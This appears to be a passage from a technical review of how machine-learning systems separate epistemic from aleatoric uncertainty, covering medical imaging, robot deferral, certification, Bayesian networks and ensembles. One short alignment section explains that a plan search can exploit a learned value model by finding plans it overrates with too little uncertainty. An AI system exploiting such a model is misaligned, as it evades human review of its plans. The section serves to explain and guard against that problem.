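*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* (López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a commercial system on X-rays from 784 emergency patients in Madrid. Its developers had trained it to detect five types of finding, including fractures and collapsed lungs. A senior radiologist also found abnormalities of the mediastinum (the central part of the chest), most often an enlarged heart, in 16% of the patients. The system detected none of these because they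 were not among the five. It could mark a finding as "doubtful", but only if it was one of the five types, so it had no way to express doubt about anything else. Its doubts were often unfounded, as only 17% of the lung opacities and half of the nodules it marked as doubtful were real.

Radiologists at that hospital look at each X-ray before they see the system's output, so they can catch what it misses. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a workflow without that safeguard, using 6,904 retinal photographs. Specialists saw only the roughly 30% of images that the software flagged for at least one of three diseases. When the workflow screened for diabetic eye disease alone, sensitivity fell from 92% to 88%, because nobody reviewed the cases the software missed. A photograph showing a disease the software was not built to find,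 such as glaucoma, would also go unreviewed unless it triggered one of the three detectors.

Content that is merely rare can cause similar errors. Medical Xpress (2021) reports a study in which a certified skin-cancer app rated 5 of 28 Merkel cell carcinomas, a rare and aggressive cancer, as low risk.

### Robots that act or defer

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* tests disturbances and new content side by side. Its classifiers recognise a person's activity from a sequence of sensor readings. A robot acts on the prediction if the uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise switches to a safer policy. The main score is the entropy of the softmax output, the class probabilities a network produces. It measures total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part.

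To disturb the input, the researchers dropped up to half of the frames in a sequence, shuffled frames or added Gaussian noise. On EGO4D, a set of first-person recordings, the classifier was right 63.5% of the time on clean data. With half the frames gone, acting only when entropy was below the threshold cut the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%. Average entropy barely changed, from 0.803 to 0.813, but it still tended to be higher for wrong predictions. Its rank correlation with error was a modest 0.30, about the same as on clean data. On a harder dataset, where the classifier was right only 46% of the time, deferring brought no benefit.

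The researchers then tested how well the score detected actions from classes they had held out of training. When they held out a random fifth of the classes, the AUROC was 0.35 on EGO4D and 0.49 and 0.42 on the other two datasets. On EGO4D, the classifier was more confident about the held-out actions than the known ones, with an average top probability of 0.74 versus 0.66. According to the paper, this is likely because the held-out actions share movements and visual features with known ones, so the classifier assigns them to the nearest known class. When the researchers held out the rarest classes instead, the AUROC on EGO4D rose to 0.67.

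The disturbances were applied only to the test data, so this experiment doesn't show how the score behaves under familiar noise. It does show that a score can be useful for one purpose and useless for another. The paper suggests choosing the threshold τ that minimises the expected cost

J(τ) = C_err × (error rate when acting) × (share acted on) + C_def × (share deferred)

where C_err is the cost of a wrong action and C_def the cost of deferring. When an error cost 20 times as much as a deferral, the best threshold was much stricter than when the two costs were similar. But the formula doesn't fix the problem with new actions. On EGO4D, a stricter threshold would tend to make the robot defer on known actions before it deferred on new ones.

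Safety also depends on the fallback. In a simple navigation simulation, collisions rose substantially when the robot's fallback was to keep driving straight rather than wait safely.

### What certification proposals ask for

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes tests for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera picture. Suppose an eagle appears in the corner of the picture, and no training picture contained an eagle. The picture is new in a literal sense, but the eagle doesn't change the aircraft's position, and the model should still give a good estimate. Valentin therefore bases the definition of "out of distribution" on whether the model's output can be trusted. If a run-time monitor accepts an input, the following should hold:

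- The input contains the features needed for the answer.
- The model recovers those features correctly.
- It combines them correctly, even if the combination is new.
- Retrained versions of the model give similar predictions.
- The stated uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is wrong.

Valentin also requires developers to build the monitor without labelled examples of out-of-distribution inputs, so that it doesn't depend on their guesses about which ones might occur.

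Under the first condition, the monitor should reject a runway hidden by thick fog even if the training data included plenty of fog. The monitor therefore covers more than epistemic uncertainty, because it flags missing information as well as new content. The distinction may not matter much during a landing, since aborting the approach can be the right response to either. But engineers reviewing the flight afterwards need to know which one caused the rejection before they decide whether to collect more training pictures.

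Valentin asks that a model's calibration err only on the side of caution, so that at least a share p of the cases it calls safe with probability p turn out to be safe. This should hold within groups such as daytime and dusk as well as on average, since underconfidence by day could hide overconfidence at dusk. Valentin estimates that, with a 10% margin of error, each group needs about 10,000 examples to keep the chance of wrongly failing a sound model below 1%. Collecting that many is feasible for common kinds of noise but much harder for rare ones.

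The fourth condition is also hard to use as a test of novelty, because retrained models can agree about an input that is new to all of them. Deep ensembles have often done well in experiments, but Valentin argues that certification also needs a principled reason to expect the models to disagree on new inputs.

When Valentin wrote, there was almost no certification process for such systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published a roadmap in 2020 and its first guidance in 2021, covering topics including learning assurance and risk mitigation. In 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration published a report on a neural network for runway landings that also estimates its own uncertainty. For cars, eleven companies had agreed on twelve principles in 2019. These include specifying the conditions a system is designed to operate in (its operational design domain) and letting the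 vehicle hand control back to its operator.

Some limits of such a domain are easy to monitor. Uber's system engaged only on mapped routes and was designed to alert the operator before the car left one. The operator was responsible for observing the weather limits. But the system can't use a map to check whether it has learned to recognise the next object on the road.

### Deferring in alignment work

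AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, want a system to defer to humans when its input is unlike its training data. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz give the example of a self-driving vehicle that hands control to a person when it gets an anomalous input.

A system might choose among plans using a model of human values learned from people's judgements of ordinary situations. Searching for the highest-rated plan will tend to turn up unusual plans that the model overrates because its training data contained nothing like them. If the model's epistemic uncertainty rises for those plans, the system can stop and ask a person. If it also rises whenever an instruction contains a typo, the system will ask so often that people may start approving plans without reading them.

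A powerful search can find plans whose rating is too high and whose estimated uncertainty is too low.

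## Why does a corruption met in training differ from one never met?

When a corruption varies in the training data, a model can learn how to find the answer despite the corruption and how large its own errors tend to be when the corruption is present. It can't learn either from data that lack the corruption. In the linear example, epistemic variance was therefore low for familiar noise and high for unfamiliar noise. Neural networks often show the same contrast, with exceptions that depend on how the network was trained.

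### Familiar and unfamiliar noise in one study

Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, tested both kinds of noise on one task. They generated grey images of 40 by 40 pixels with a noisy background. Half also contain a bright spot, and the network estimates the spot's amplitude, which sets its size and brightness. The correct amplitude for an image without a spot is 0.

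The network is a Bayesian neural network, in which training gives each weight a bell curve of plausible values instead of a single number. The researchers run an image through the network many times (100 in the main experiments), drawing new weights each time, and use the standard deviation of the estimates as the epistemic uncertainty. With each estimate ŷ, the network also outputs a standard deviation σ, which serves as the aleatoric uncertainty. Apart from a constant, its training loss for a true amplitude y is

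(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) + log σ

If the squared errors on some type of image average v, this loss is lowest when σ² = v. Noisier training images cause larger errors, so the network learns to output a larger σ for them. If training includes no such images, the network has no errors from which to learn the right σ.

To test familiar noise, the team trained a network on 15,000 images with background noise levels drawn evenly from 1 to 2048, then tested it at nine fixed levels: 1, 256, 512 and so on up to 2048. Epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant across the levels, while aleatoric uncertainty generally rose.

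The exception was level 1, where aleatoric uncertainty was abnormally high even though the images had almost no noise. Ancell and colleagues suggest that images without noise look so alike that if one gets a high value by chance, many others will too. Another possible cause is that such images were rare in training. With levels drawn evenly, only about 73 of the 15,000 images would have had a level of 10 or less.

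They used salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels pure black or pure white, as the unfamiliar noise. A network trained on 10,000 images without it gave higher epistemic uncertainty as the share of corrupted pixels grew. They then built a detector that flagged any image whose epistemic uncertainty exceeded that of 95% of ordinary images. When 40% of the pixels were corrupted, the detector flagged more of the images as the training set grew from 100 to 60,000 images. The linear example behaves the same way.

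The detector did less well on ImageNet photographs of everyday objects, which have nothing to do with bright spots. The paper is inconsistent about how many of these the detector flagged. Its plot shows the share flagged levelling off at 0.6 to 0.7, but the text gives roughly 60% to 70% as the share not flagged. The plot's axis and caption both refer to the share flagged, so the text is probably wrong and the detector probably missed 30% to 40% of the photographs. Epistemic uncertainty also separated these photographs from ordinary images less clearly than it separated images with salt-and-pepper noise.

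A task with one bright spot and one number to estimate is much simpler than recognising animals in a wood. The two halves of the contrast also come from different networks, and the study did not test whether adding salt-and-pepper noise to the training data makes the extra epistemic uncertainty disappear. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives some support for the first half from a more practical task, modelling how insulation material degrades. Measurement noise of 2%, 4% and 6% of the signal's maximum raised aleatoric uncertainty step by step, while epistemic uncertainty stayed comparatively stable.

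### Pixels that are always black

Work by Izmailov and colleagues on Bayesian networks explains how unfamiliar noise can raise epistemic uncertainty. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on an always-black pixel is multiplied by 0 each time, so it doesn't affect any training prediction.

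By their Lemma 1, if the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, the weight's posterior is exactly its prior, however many digits the network is trained on. This is because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and the likelihood (the probability that the weights assign to the training answers) is the same whatever value this weight takes.

Suppose there are 100 always-black pixels, the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and a corruption raises all 100 pixels to 0.5. The corruption then adds 0.5 times the sum of 100 random weights to the neuron's total, and this added amount has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5 across draws from the posterior. Different draws therefore give different results for the same image, so measured epistemic uncertainty can rise.

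Unlike in a linear model, the average prediction also changes. Many neurons pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. If such a neuron's total is 0 on a clean image, its output is also 0. On the corrupted image, only the positive totals get through, so the average output is about 2. Later layers then receive values they never received in training, and accuracy can fall.

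Proposition 2, the general result, applies to any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant throughout the training data, not only to black pixels. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always match, their difference is always 0, so the network can't learn from the data how to respond when they differ. Noise that changes only one of the two pixels creates such a difference. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over the image, the result holds for patterns within the patches that the filter covers.

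Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to MNIST digits along chosen directions, each a pattern of changes across the pixels. The noise badly hurt the Bayesian network, but not an individual network trained in the usual way, when it was added along the 50 directions in which the training digits varied least. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the digits varied most.

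They also argue that corruptions that break such regularities should do the most harm. Random noise usually breaks them, while rotating or shifting a digit mostly preserves them. In their tests, Bayesian networks did badly on several kinds of noise and were most competitive on rotated, sheared, scaled and shifted digits. With fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

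The largest gap they highlight comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On the most heavily pixelated test images, a Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and a single ordinary network was right 69% of the time. On clean images, the Bayesian network was more accurate by over five percentage points. Sampling accurately from the posterior takes so much computation that most of their experiments used small networks.

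This mechanism may not fully explain the salt-and-pepper result of Ancell and colleagues. Their training images had background noise, so probably few or no pixels had a constant value. Salt-and-pepper noise may have raised the uncertainty because its jumps to pure black and white were larger or more abrupt than anything in training. Noise ten times stronger than usual had a similar effect in the linear example.

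### Why ordinary networks can miss the novelty

Ordinary training looks for a single good setting of the weights, usually by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. This penalty corresponds to a prior centred on 0. The weight on an always-black pixel affects only the penalty, so training pushes it towards 0. If noise later lights up that pixel, the network multiplies the noise by roughly 0, and its predictions barely change. The network keeps its accuracy in this case because the penalty builds in an assumption that unused pixels don't matter.

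A deep ensemble consists of several such networks, so it is robust for the same reason. But if every member ignores a pixel, noise there can't make them disagree, and the ensemble gives no sign that the input is new. Izmailov and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the unused weights stay at their random starting values. Members with different starting values would then respond differently to the noise, much like draws from the prior. So the penalty, a routine training choice made for other reasons, can affect whether an ensemble reacts to a new corruption.

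This may partly explain why ensemble results vary so much. Aldomà and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and found that deep ensembles gave very similar estimates of epistemic uncertainty for clean and noisy images, even as the noise increased.

Other studies found a rise in epistemic uncertainty. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested an ensemble of three networks that outline brain tumours, using 271 cases with synthetic corruptions. Disagreement between the networks rose by about 23% under a severe bias field (a gradual change in brightness across the scan) and by about 31% under severe blur. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) studied images of facial expressions. Its epistemic score separated corrupted from clean images with an average AUROC of 0.70 at the highest severity of five main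 corruptions. Over a wider range of corruptions and severities, the AUROC was 0.69 for impulse noise (similar to salt-and-pepper noise) but only 0.50, no better than guessing, for elastic distortion.

A method can react strongly to noise and still predict poorly. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, the method that reached an AUROC of 0.934 on noisy digits classified only 48% of those digits correctly, while another method in the same test classified 90% correctly. The noise brightened pixels in MNIST's black borders, which is the situation Lemma 1 describes, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the errors.

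### Training on one noise and meeting another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested whether training on some corruptions prepares a network for others. They trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 classes. A network trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion, but the skill rarely transferred to others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise left accuracy near chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

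The researchers then trained two networks, each on every distortion in the set except one, leaving out uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each network became accurate on all eight conditions it trained on, but its accuracy on the omitted noise was only about 11% to 14%. Guessing would give about 6%. A network trained on the missing noise exceeded 70%, so the images still contained enough information to identify most of the objects.

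This experiment measured accuracy, not uncertainty. The failures would do less harm if epistemic uncertainty rose when they occurred, but it might not. In a separate test of standard networks that hadn't been trained on distortions, one network classified almost every image that had strong uniform noise as "bottle". If every member of an ensemble made the same mistake with high confidence, their disagreement would be close to zero.

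A later paper, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), reports that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise also helps with corruptions that were not in the training data. But standard adversarial training, which uses tiny changes designed to fool the network, strongly reduced accuracy on some common corruptions, especially fog and low contrast.

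*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It represents each image change as a point in a feature space and measures how close the changes used in training are to those used in testing. Closeness correlated strongly with accuracy. Several recent training methods did much worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corrupted ImageNet pictures. Training on one corruption can therefore help with similar ones, but people can't reliably judge by eye which corruptions are similar for a network.

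### Large pretrained models

Training images from the web already include many of the corruptions that researchers once used to test models on unfamiliar input. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and easily found images with noise, blur, bad weather and compression like those in ImageNet-C. For a model trained on such a collection, ImageNet-C is therefore mostly a test of familiar corruptions.

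The team therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be very rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, so networks no longer always fail on new distortions as severely as they did in 2018.

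New distortions still lowered accuracy considerably. The team tested one large model, pretrained on two billion web images, on a 16-class task before and after further training on the six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 42.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 35.4 |
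| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 27.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 25.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 9.6 |

These figures help separate errors due to ignorance from errors due to lost information. On average, the model was wrong on 43% of distorted images before the extra training and on 12% afterwards. Suitable data removed about 30 points of error, so that part was reducible. The remaining 12% includes errors from information that the distortions destroyed and from anything the model still failed to learn. Li and colleagues caution that the retrained model probably relies on cues that people wouldn't use, so the gain doesn't show that it became more robust in general.

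In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 corrupted settings. The models often performed well under strong noise and compression. Enlarging an image by resampling it, or warping it elastically, lowered scores by up to 34 percentage points on one of the two question sets. On the same set, mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 other corruptions did at their highest severity.

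Familiarity could explain part of this pattern, since dark photographs are far more common than upside-down ones. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that vision-language models withstand many common corruptions because their training data contain so many examples of them. Neither study tests this by changing the training data. Saxena and colleagues also point to the design of the models, which have different weaknesses even at similar sizes.

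The experiments with large models described here measure accuracy, so they don't show whether epistemic uncertainty rises when a distortion is new to such a model. That question is also harder to study in these models, because someone who adds blur to a test image can no longer assume the blur is unfamiliar, and it is difficult to check billions of training images for it.

### How a nuisance can be unfamiliar

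A nuisance can be unfamiliar even if the training data contained something like it. The table gives four cases for the wildlife camera.

| What is new | Training photographs | New photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Fog and rain | A cracked lens |
| Strength | Thin fog | Fog twice as thick |
| Combination | Fog by day, clear nights | Fog at night |
| Pairing with a class | Foxes in fog, dogs in sunshine | A dog in fog |

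The experiments by Geirhos and colleagues and the LAION-C distortions concern new kinds of nuisance. When a known kind appears at a new strength, familiarity tends to fade gradually. Ancell and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on 5,000 four-pixel images drawn from a known distribution, so they could calculate how likely any test image was. Epistemic uncertainty was roughly inversely proportional to that likelihood. An image within the training range could therefore still get high epistemic uncertainty if images like it were rare.

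Stronger corruption often also destroys information, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise too, but a network may not estimate the change correctly. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) gave networks both a measurement and its uncertainty. The networks still often estimated the input uncertainty incorrectly as the researchers added more noise.

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and on six corruptions applied one at a time, then tested them on 160 new sequences of two to six of these corruptions. On single corruptions, accuracy was close to that of a network trained and tested on clean images. It was far above chance for pairs, but rarely above chance for sequences of five or six.

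Stacking corruptions makes an image harder to recognise even for a model trained on the combination, so part of this decline comes from lost information. But some pairs, such as inverting the colours and rotating the image by 90 degrees, can be undone exactly and so lose no information. With ordinary training, accuracy on these pairs was still lower than on clean images. Making the network's internal features more alike across the single corruptions helped only slightly.

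A new pairing is the hardest case to spot, because the animal and the weather may each be familiar. As in the linear example, an exact posterior would leave open which of the two determines the label, so epistemic uncertainty would rise for a dog in fog. But the members of an ensemble might all learn the easier rule, that fog means fox, and confidently label the dog a fox.

*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) studied shortcuts, which are features that predict the class in training but don't determine it. The researchers trained ensembles of three and five networks on handwritten digits with various shortcuts, then tested them on a digit left out of training. Ensembles trained with a strong shortcut disagreed more than those trained without one. With a weaker shortcut, disagreement rose less in the ensembles of five and did not rise in the ensembles of three.

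## Do current estimates keep noise out of epistemic uncertainty?

The cleanest test is to add noise to the training labels. A researcher who changes labels at random knows how much noise the data contain, and the images stay the same, so the inputs contain nothing new. If an estimate of epistemic uncertainty still rises steeply with the noise, it probably includes randomness in the labels as well as the model's lack of knowledge.

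### Swapped cats and dogs

Aldomà and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10. They swapped between 0% and 50% of the "cat" and "dog" labels in the training set and trained ensembles of small convolutional networks on each version. With 10% of the labels swapped, a learner that recognises every cat should give "dog" a probability of 0.1, because one in ten cat photographs has that label. Its aleatoric uncertainty is then 0.47 bits. With 50% swapped, it is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss.

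As the share grew, accuracy fell and average aleatoric uncertainty rose. Average epistemic uncertainty stayed about constant, with at most a mild fall at the highest noise levels. This is good evidence against a large leak of noise into epistemic uncertainty, but weaker evidence against a small one, because cats and dogs make up only a fifth of CIFAR-10. An average over all ten classes would show only a fifth of any rise confined to those two.

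At every noise level, images with higher aleatoric uncertainty also tended to have higher epistemic uncertainty, a pattern the averages don't show. The curve relating the two hardly changed as the noise increased. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that the link comes from how the model represents uncertainty, not from the noise they added. Flagging the images with the highest epistemic scores will therefore tend to select ambiguous ones.

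### What an ideal learner would do

Even an ideal learner's epistemic uncertainty can rise with label noise, depending on how we measure it. In the linear model for shoulder height, the labels are the recorded heights, and their noise had variance 1. With noise variance σ², the posterior variance of w₁ after 100 examples is 1/(1 + 100/σ²). Raising σ² from 1 to 4 raises the epistemic variance for a clean input from 0.0099 to 0.0385, because each noisier height gives less information about w₁.

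Mutual information barely changes, going from 0.0071 bits to 0.0069. For an epistemic variance s, it equals ½ log₂(1 + s/σ²). The weight is less certain, but the next noisy height would also provide less information about it, and the two effects nearly cancel. So under label noise, mutual information should stay flat, while epistemic variance should rise somewhat even if the method is perfect.

In the same formula, raising σ² from 1 to 4 lowers the mutual information for the badger from 0.50 bits to 0.17, although the model has learned nothing more about striped faces. Label noise can therefore make the estimate for new content too low, even while the estimate for familiar inputs stays flat.

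### Training the whole network or only its last layer

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) splits mutual information into a contribution from each class. For class k, the contribution is about Var[p_k]/(2μ_k), where μ_k and Var[p_k] are the mean and variance of the class's probability across posterior samples. The contributions add up to roughly the mutual information. A doctor could use them to see whether a model's epistemic uncertainty concerns a harmless condition or a dangerous one.

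They used label noise to check whether either quantity absorbs randomness. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, retrained the model at each level, and measured both uncertainties on clean test images. Their ratio is

R = (relative rise in epistemic uncertainty) / (relative rise in aleatoric uncertainty)

They treat 0 as perfect separation, 1 as full entanglement, and anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. The table gives the absolute value of the ratio for mutual information. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small images of clothing.

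| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, trained end to end | CIFAR-10, trained end to end | CIFAR-10, frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.344 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.832 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 |

For the last column, the researchers froze the weights of a large network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a Bayesian final layer. The sum of the class contributions behaved much like mutual information. It stayed below 0.05 with end-to-end training and ranged from 0.76 to 1.97 with the frozen network.

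Toure and Stephens attribute the contrast to the training method, since the dataset and the type of posterior are the same. But the network they trained end to end has three small convolutional layers, while the frozen one is a much deeper ResNet. The type of posterior also matters a lot. The figures above come from a low-rank posterior, which restricts how the weights can vary together. With an unrestricted posterior on the same frozen network, the ratio was 0.325 at 10% noise and between 0.145 and 0.026 at the higher levels, so freezing a network doesn't always prevent the separation.

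A low ratio doesn't guarantee a flat estimate either. With half the labels replaced, the unrestricted posterior had a ratio of only 0.026, but its mutual information had risen by 85%, from 0.039 to 0.072 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The ratio was low because aleatoric uncertainty had risen by more than 30 times its starting value. The low-rank posterior's mutual information rose from 0.0045 to 0.047 nats. That rise of 0.043 nats is similar to the unrestricted posterior's 0.033, but the low-rank posterior's ratio is 28 times as large.

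Someone setting an alarm threshold would benefit from comparing how much label noise and new content each raise epistemic uncertainty in the same model. The label-noise experiments don't include this comparison.

Still, end-to-end training gave low ratios with other methods too. On Fashion-MNIST, the average ratio was about 0.11 for the unrestricted posterior and 0.10 for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its predictions vary. Toure and Stephens also cite de Jong and colleagues (2026), who found that ensembles of pretrained networks separate the two uncertainties less well than ensembles trained from scratch.

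### Why noisy labels are not noisy pictures

The requirement that epistemic uncertainty stay flat under familiar noise is about noise in the input, such as fog in a wildlife camera's photographs. A researcher can test it by showing one model a clear photograph and a foggy one. Studies of label noise, such as a volunteer's mistakes in labeling foxes, don't test this requirement, because the researcher trains several models on different labels and shows them all the same clean photographs.

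Label noise is also always familiar, because it exists only in the training data. The model can learn how often labels are wrong, and the noise doesn't change how test pictures look. Fog changes the picture, so ensemble members may respond to it differently even if they agree on how unreliable the labels were.

Passing the label test therefore shows that an estimate can identify randomness that appeared in training, but the estimate could still rise every time the weather changes.

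### Was the corruption in the training data?

A rise in epistemic uncertainty on a corrupted input counts against an estimate only if the model's training included that corruption. The table checks this for four studies of corrupted inputs.

| Study | Corruption | Present in training? | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* | Gaussian noise on handwritten digits | No | Separated noisy from clean digits with AUROC 0.934 |
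| *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* | Five corruptions of face images, at the highest severity | None mentioned | Separated corrupted from clean faces with average AUROC 0.699 |
| *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* | Image noise, occlusion, typing errors and rephrasing | None mentioned in the reference examples | Rose under every disturbance |
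| Aldomà and colleagues | Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images | No | Hardly differed between noisy and clean images |

Judging by their descriptions, all four studies test known content under an unfamiliar nuisance, the case on which researchers disagree. So neither the rises in the top three rows nor the flat result in the last row shows whether the requirement is met.

The digit study shows why a rise in epistemic uncertainty on noisy inputs can be correct. Its classifier combines three evidential networks, which output a virtual count of examples for each class instead of just a probability. Its accuracy fell from about 98% on clean digits to 48% on noisy ones. The Bayesian method with an AUROC of 0.788 still got 90% of the noisy digits right, so most remained recognisable. At least four-fifths of the evidential classifier's errors must therefore have come from what it had not learned, and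 a high epistemic score was appropriate.

The same classifier correctly identified only 61.7% of digits shifted three pixels to the right, and its epistemic score separated the shifted digits from the originals with an AUROC of 0.925. The shift removes almost no detail, so suitable training could probably have prevented nearly all of those errors.

The score in that study is the highest entropy that any mixture of the three predictions can reach, minus the lowest entropy of any single prediction. It is hard to compare with other results because it differs from mutual information. If one network gives "fox" a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.95, the score is 0.71 bits, while the mutual information is 0.21 bits.

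The face study used mutual information from an ensemble of five networks. At the highest corruption severity, a single network's accuracy fell from 85% to 61%, so some rise in uncertainty was warranted. However, the epistemic AUROC averaged only 0.588 over eleven corruptions and all severities. The study used some corruptions to train a separate program that decides what to do with each image, but it doesn't describe using any to train the ensemble.

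### When epistemic uncertainty means distance

In visual grounding, a model takes a picture and an instruction and finds the object the instruction refers to. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* estimates uncertainty from outside the model, by looking up similar cases in a held-out set of labelled examples. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when there are many similar cases with mixed results, while epistemic uncertainty is high when there are few similar cases.

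Examples further from the new case count less. An example's weight is multiplied by exp(−10d) for each kind of similarity (text, image, and the match between them), where d is the distance for that kind. If blur moves a photograph 0.1 further from all its neighbours in the image comparison, every weight falls to 37% of its former value.

As a simplified example, suppose the neighbours had a combined weight of 20 and the model was right for half of them. If we treat the success rate as a single unknown with the study's weak prior, its variance is 0.25/22, or about 0.011. The blur reduces the combined weight to about 7.4, which raises the variance to about 0.027. Epistemic uncertainty more than doubles, although the object and the instruction haven't changed.

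This score would rise for almost anything that makes an input look unlike the stored examples. An unusual paraphrase raised it, even though the researchers had asked a language model to preserve the meaning. They count these rises as evidence that the score detects out-of-distribution inputs. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how well the held-out set covers a case, but such a score can't distinguish a blurred familiar object from a new one.

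The researchers also added the disturbances only when calculating uncertainty, and took the model's predictions from the clean inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model's errors rose with its uncertainty. Adding blurred pictures to the held-out set would give a blurred input closer neighbours and should lower its uncertainty score, but the researchers don't report that test.

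### The missing experiment

Few studies test epistemic uncertainty on corruptions that the model trained on. Ancell and colleagues did so with background noise, and the estimate stayed roughly constant. Their experiment used small artificial images, and none of the four studies in the table includes a similar test on natural photographs.

To test whether an estimate keeps noise out of epistemic uncertainty, a researcher could train one ensemble on clear photographs and another on a mixture of clear and blurred ones, then show both the same blurred images and the same photographs of animals absent from both training sets. If the estimate meets the requirement, blur should raise epistemic uncertainty much less in the ensemble trained on it, while the new animals should still raise it in both. Adding test images with stronger blur than any in the training sets would show how strong blur must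 be before it is no longer familiar to the ensemble trained on it.

*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* describes a suitable training method. Each time the network trains on an image, the method applies a random change, such as added noise, and keeps the original label. It can also leave some images unchanged. But the researchers trained all the models in their experiments on clean digits, so they did not test the method there.

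### Why the two estimates move together

Researchers call two estimates entangled when one responds to the source of uncertainty that the other should measure. This happens partly because an ensemble calculates both estimates from the same set of predictions, and Aldomà and colleagues point out that entropy is a nonlinear function of those predictions.

Suppose two networks estimate the odds of "fox" against "dog", and their log-odds differ by 1. If the log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5, the probabilities of "fox" are 0.62 and 0.38, and the mutual information is 0.044 bits. If the log-odds are 4.5 and 3.5, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97, and the mutual information is only 0.003 bits. The same disagreement in log-odds gives about 14 times as much mutual information when the picture is ambiguous.

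An exact posterior can largely offset this. Suppose a model estimates the share of foxes separately for two types of picture, with equally many examples of each. Its posterior over the log-odds is wider for the type where nearly all the animals are foxes, and this extra spread largely makes up for the smaller effect that log-odds have on entropy there. Separately trained networks are not guaranteed to show the extra spread.

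Some correlation may also be real. Dim photographs might be both harder to read and rarer in the training set, in which case a good model should give higher estimates of both uncertainties. According to Toure and Stephens, de Jong and colleagues prove that valid estimates must be somewhat correlated. They propose a different criterion, orthogonality, which roughly means that a change in one source of uncertainty should not change the estimate of the other. No current method fully achieves it.

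This helps explain the cat-and-dog result. The average epistemic estimate barely changed when the researchers added label noise, as orthogonality requires when noise increases. The correlation across images persisted because it compares different images within one model, and those images can differ in rarity as well as ambiguity.

### Ambiguous faces

The face study allows a rare outside check on aleatoric uncertainty, because ten people labelled the expression in every image. Where they disagreed, the expression itself is probably ambiguous. Aleatoric uncertainty should track this disagreement, while epistemic uncertainty should detect corrupted images. Aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the disagreement, but epistemic uncertainty reached 0.59. Epistemic uncertainty detected the corruptions with an average AUROC of 0.599, and aleatoric uncertainty with 0.587. The two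 estimates therefore performed almost equally well on both tasks.

This caused a large practical problem. The study proposes rejecting images with high epistemic uncertainty while keeping ambiguous but ordinary faces and reporting their ambiguity. With the threshold set to reject 70% of corrupted images, the system kept only 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 9.8% for a rule based on a single network's confidence. The system therefore rejected a larger share of the ambiguous faces (82%) than of the corrupted images.

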